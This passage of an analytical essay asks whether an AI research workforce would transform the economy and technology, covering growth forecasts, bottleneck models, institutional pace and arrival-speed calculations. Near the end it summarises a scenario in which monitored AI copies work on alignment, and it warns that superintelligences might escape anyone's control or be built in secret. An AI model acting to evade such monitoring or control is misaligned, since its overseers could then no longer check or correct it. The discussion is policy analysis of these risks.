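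Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. On such tasks, AI already costs less than the price in Karnofsky's definition, but it can't yet do enough kinds of work.

Economic forecasts depend heavily on how much work AI can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. If AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, economic growth rises to 15% a year. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. RAND, a policy research organization, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. By 2045 the second economy is three times as large as the first, assuming developers have solved safety and alignment problems.

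AI that can do today's most valuable work may still not be transformative, because that work's share of economic output can shrink. Inference Magazine points out that farming once made up 90% of output and now makes up 0.8%. Machines made food cheap, so people spent their money on other things. If AI makes programming and legal research nearly free, their share could shrink in the same way, and total output would depend increasingly on whatever AI still can't do. Economists call this the Baumol effect. AI could pass Karnofsky's test, which he tied to the jobs of 2016, and still raise growth by much less than those jobs' share of wages would suggest.

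### Whether a shortage of thinking holds progress back

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the strongest case that cognitive labor is the limit on technological progress. In their Forethought paper, they argue that once AI contributes about as much research effort as people do, total research effort begins to grow at close to AI's much faster rate. They conclude that this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

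To show how much that is, they imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. People would walk on the moon in mid-1929. Antibiotics, the structure of DNA, nuclear power, digital computers and the internet would all arrive by 1935.

They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning and simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less, because experiments in those fields are slow or expensive.

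The economist Benjamin Jones builds his whole model around such differences. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Two textbook formulas, simpler than a full model of a field, show how these features interact. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the tasks and is *p* times as productive as people at them. If each project needs a fixed amount of every task, then:

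speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *p*)

If extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, the speedup might instead be *p*ˢ.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI's productivity at them | Speedup with strong bottlenecks | Speedup with weak bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000× | 2 | 32 |
| 50% | 1,000,000× | 2 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000× | 5 | 250 |
| 80% | 1,000,000× | 5 | 63,000 |
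| 99% | 1,000× | 91 | 930 |
| 99% | 1,000,000× | 100 | 870,000 |

When bottlenecks are strong, making AI a thousand times better at the tasks it already does achieves almost nothing. Jones calls the benefit of such improvements the "marginal returns to intelligence". When these returns are low, a field needs AI that can take over more of its tasks.

Many fields with slow physical tests are probably closer to the strong case. Cleverer designers cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that is superhuman in every area may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and regulation take time.

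One reply is that AI could work on the bottlenecks, for example by replacing some experiments with simulations, getting more information from each trial, or designing machines that run many more trials at once. This would raise AI's share of the tasks, and in the table, going from 80% to 99% makes the speedup about 20 times larger. How far AI can reduce the bottlenecks has to be measured in each field, and nobody has done this for most fields.

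Another reply is that even a modest speedup produces large changes given enough time. A fivefold speedup is much smaller than a thousandfold one, but it still delivers a century of progress in 20 years, and a twofold speedup does so in 50. Since most bottlenecks slow progress without stopping it, this is the best argument that the end state would be transformative on any timescale.

It also proves less than it appears to. Human researchers working without AI would presumably also make a century of progress if given a century. If the timescale doesn't matter, AI adds nothing that people wouldn't have reached in the end. Some discoveries may be beyond human minds, but the argument about headcounts doesn't depend on those. A fairer test is how much sooner the world would make the same progress with AI.

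### The pace of institutions

A new drug also needs regulators to approve it, hospitals to buy it and doctors to prescribe it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They describe the view that superintelligence would simply overcome such obstacles as "technological determinism", and cite predictions of a compressed century as an example.

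The dispute is about speed. Kapoor and his coauthors describe advanced AI as a transformative technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, had taken a similar position, counting electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal".

The historical evidence mostly supports their view. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920. Intel and others sold microprocessors from the early 1970s, but people bought only 20 million personal computers in 1990. Electric lighting and the home computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

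Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion through growth theory. They accept that standard models allow AI to cause explosive growth, and they expect rapid gains in capability. But they list five conditions that all have to hold before growth reaches double digits:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, and don't shift to personal services or scarce physical goods.
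- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy too much value.
- AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so their claims are compatible with an eventual transformation. Inference Magazine is a little more optimistic about the near term and expects AI to add 3% to 9% a year to growth, probably toward the lower end.

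The usual reply is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. In Epoch AI's recorded discussion *AI in 2040*, one participant calls its spread "extraordinarily fast" and says the expected roadblocks haven't appeared so far. The participants forecast 10% annual growth by 2035, and joke that economists will find this insane while AI researchers will find it insanely low.

Early adoption is weak evidence about the harder cases, though. An office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without asking anyone, but a new drug has to be approved and a new power station has to be built before anyone can use them.

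Kapoor and colleagues have a more persuasive reply to their own objection. Others stop once they have identified a bottleneck, but they go on to analyze how it could be eased. If clinical trials are the slow step in medicine, the next step is to find out whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators would have to change to accept them. People can reform institutions, but only if they agree to do it, and having many AI researchers doesn't shorten an argument over values or a dispute between agencies.

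They also doubt that AI can do as much of the work as forecasters assume. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

### The same workforce in 2 years or in 30

A rough calculation shows how much the arrival date matters compared with the bottlenecks. The calculation assumes an end state of 100 million experts, all doing research at 10 times human speed. It also assumes that the world has 10 million human researchers today, whose number grows by 4% a year. The useful measure is how long the world takes to reach the technology that people alone would reach in 100 years.

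In the standard equation for research progress, that level depends on the total research effort up to then. Human research effort would grow 50-fold over the century, for a total of about 1,240 times today's annual effort. The AI experts outnumber today's researchers ten to one and work ten times as fast, so they supply 100 years' worth of today's effort every year and need a little over 12 years to do the century's research.

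That assumes adding workers doesn't make each one less productive. The table also includes a parallelization exponent of 0.5 and two cases where experiments, construction and institutions limit progress to a fixed multiple of the human pace.

| What limits progress | AI workforce arrives in 2 years | AI workforce arrives in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research labor only, exponent of 1 | 14 years | 42 years |
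| Research labor only, exponent of 0.5 | 12 years | 38 years |
| Other bottlenecks, at most 5 times the human pace | 22 years | 44 years |
| Other bottlenecks, at most twice the human pace | 51 years | 65 years |
| No AI researchers | 100 years | 100 years |

The exponent hardly changes the result, because crowding also slows the human researchers in the comparison.

If only labor limits research, even the late workforce brings the technology of the next century forward by about 60 years. That seems enough to call the end state transformative at either date. With the tightest bottleneck, an early workforce brings that technology forward by 49 years and a late one by 35.

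Of the three premises, the claim that cognitive labor limits progress matters most. Suppose the workforce arrives in two years. Getting the arrival date wrong by 28 years would put a forecast of the outcome off by 26 to 28 years, while overlooking the tightest bottleneck would put it off by 37 to 39 years. The bottleneck also determines what kind of change people would experience. Doubling the pace of progress might raise economic growth from 2% to about 4%, close to what Moll and Imas consider a sensible baseline.

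Even that would add up if it lasted. An economy growing 2% a year is 7 times larger after a century, and one growing 4% a year is 50 times larger. So with strong bottlenecks the argument can still succeed by Karnofsky's standard, although the change would take several generations. It fails by the standard of explosive growth.

The premise that such a workforce will exist is the least demanding. Over several decades, it mainly requires chips and software to keep improving, even if much more slowly than now. The premise about valuable work is closely tied to the one about bottlenecks. If AI could also run the experiments, build the laboratories and obtain the approvals, many of the limits in the table would loosen. An enormous workforce that could do everything except those tasks would still face those limits.

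### What a slower arrival changes

The 100 million experts can do the same amount of work per year whenever they arrive. They would have 100 times the capacity of human researchers if they arrived today and about 31 times if they arrived in 30 years, because the number of human researchers would more than triple in the meantime.

The far larger change is in the time people have to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it, above all human thought and conversation. In their compressed decade, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They compare this to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

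Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed the first COVID vaccine. A two-week wait is trivial in a 30-year transition, but it's 2% of a two-year one.

A fast arrival would also favor threats that need little physical work over the defenses against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design either, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

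In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030 because displaced workers need time to find new occupations. If the same change took 30 years, many of those workers would retire before AI replaced them, and their children could choose different careers.

Speed also affects who holds power. Suppose a leading company's AI workforce grows from 7 million human-equivalents to a billion, and a rival follows the same path six months behind:

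- If the growth takes two years, the workforce multiplies 12-fold each year. The rival always has about 29% as many workers as the leader.
- If it takes 30 years, the workforce grows 18% a year, and the rival has about 92% as many.

The same six-month lead is overwhelming in one case and barely noticeable in the other. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly "out-think and out-execute" everyone else. A later arrival could leave several companies and countries with similar workforces, whereas an early one leaves a single winner.

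A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so an end state that arrives in two years has to run mostly on sites that companies have already begun. It would also depend on today's laboratories, hospitals and power grids. Thirty years is enough time to rebuild much of this infrastructure, and is about as long as households took to adopt electric light.

### A deliberately slower route

The most detailed proposal for taking longer is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by several of the people behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* recommends a route it calls "Plan A". The project doesn't expect governments to follow this plan, but it predicts what would happen if they did. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to the project's announcement,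 superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author cowrote *AI 2027* and parts of the new scenario, explains how the delay would work. The two countries locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. They gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Millions to billions of closely monitored copies of these AIs then work on alignment and most of the world's other problems before anyone builds something smarter.

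Plan A therefore aims to reach an end state much like the one in the headcount forecasts and stay there for several years. Its main purpose is to change who controls the workforce and how well people can check it. Plan A predicts that without such a deal, a tiny group, or even one person, will control the world's only superintelligences for some months, if anyone can control them at all.

The delay has to end eventually. *Introducing Plan A* lists several dangers in going too slowly:

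- Agreements fall apart. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last arms control treaty in the New START series expired in 2026.
- A country could use the hidden 1.5% of chips to build dangerous AI in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take a little over a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a small laboratory could train a system that now needs a data center the size of a city.
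- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might have helped prevent remain dangerous in the meantime.

For these reasons, a 30-year arrival may not be safer than a 10-year one in every respect, even though it would give institutions more time.

Plan A is slow only compared with *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, even with strict limits on AI progress and robot production. Growth this fast could also start a new arms race. If one country's economy grew 150% a year and another's grew 100%, the ratio of the first to the second would rise ninefold in ten years, so the scenario confines the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitor.

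The plan's politics depend on this growth. As AI takes over most office jobs, governments pay every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If trials, construction and institutions instead held growth to 5% a year, the world economy after a decade would be 1.6 times its current size. The pause could still give alignment researchers the time they wanted, but governments would have to support displaced workers with an economy not much bigger than today's.
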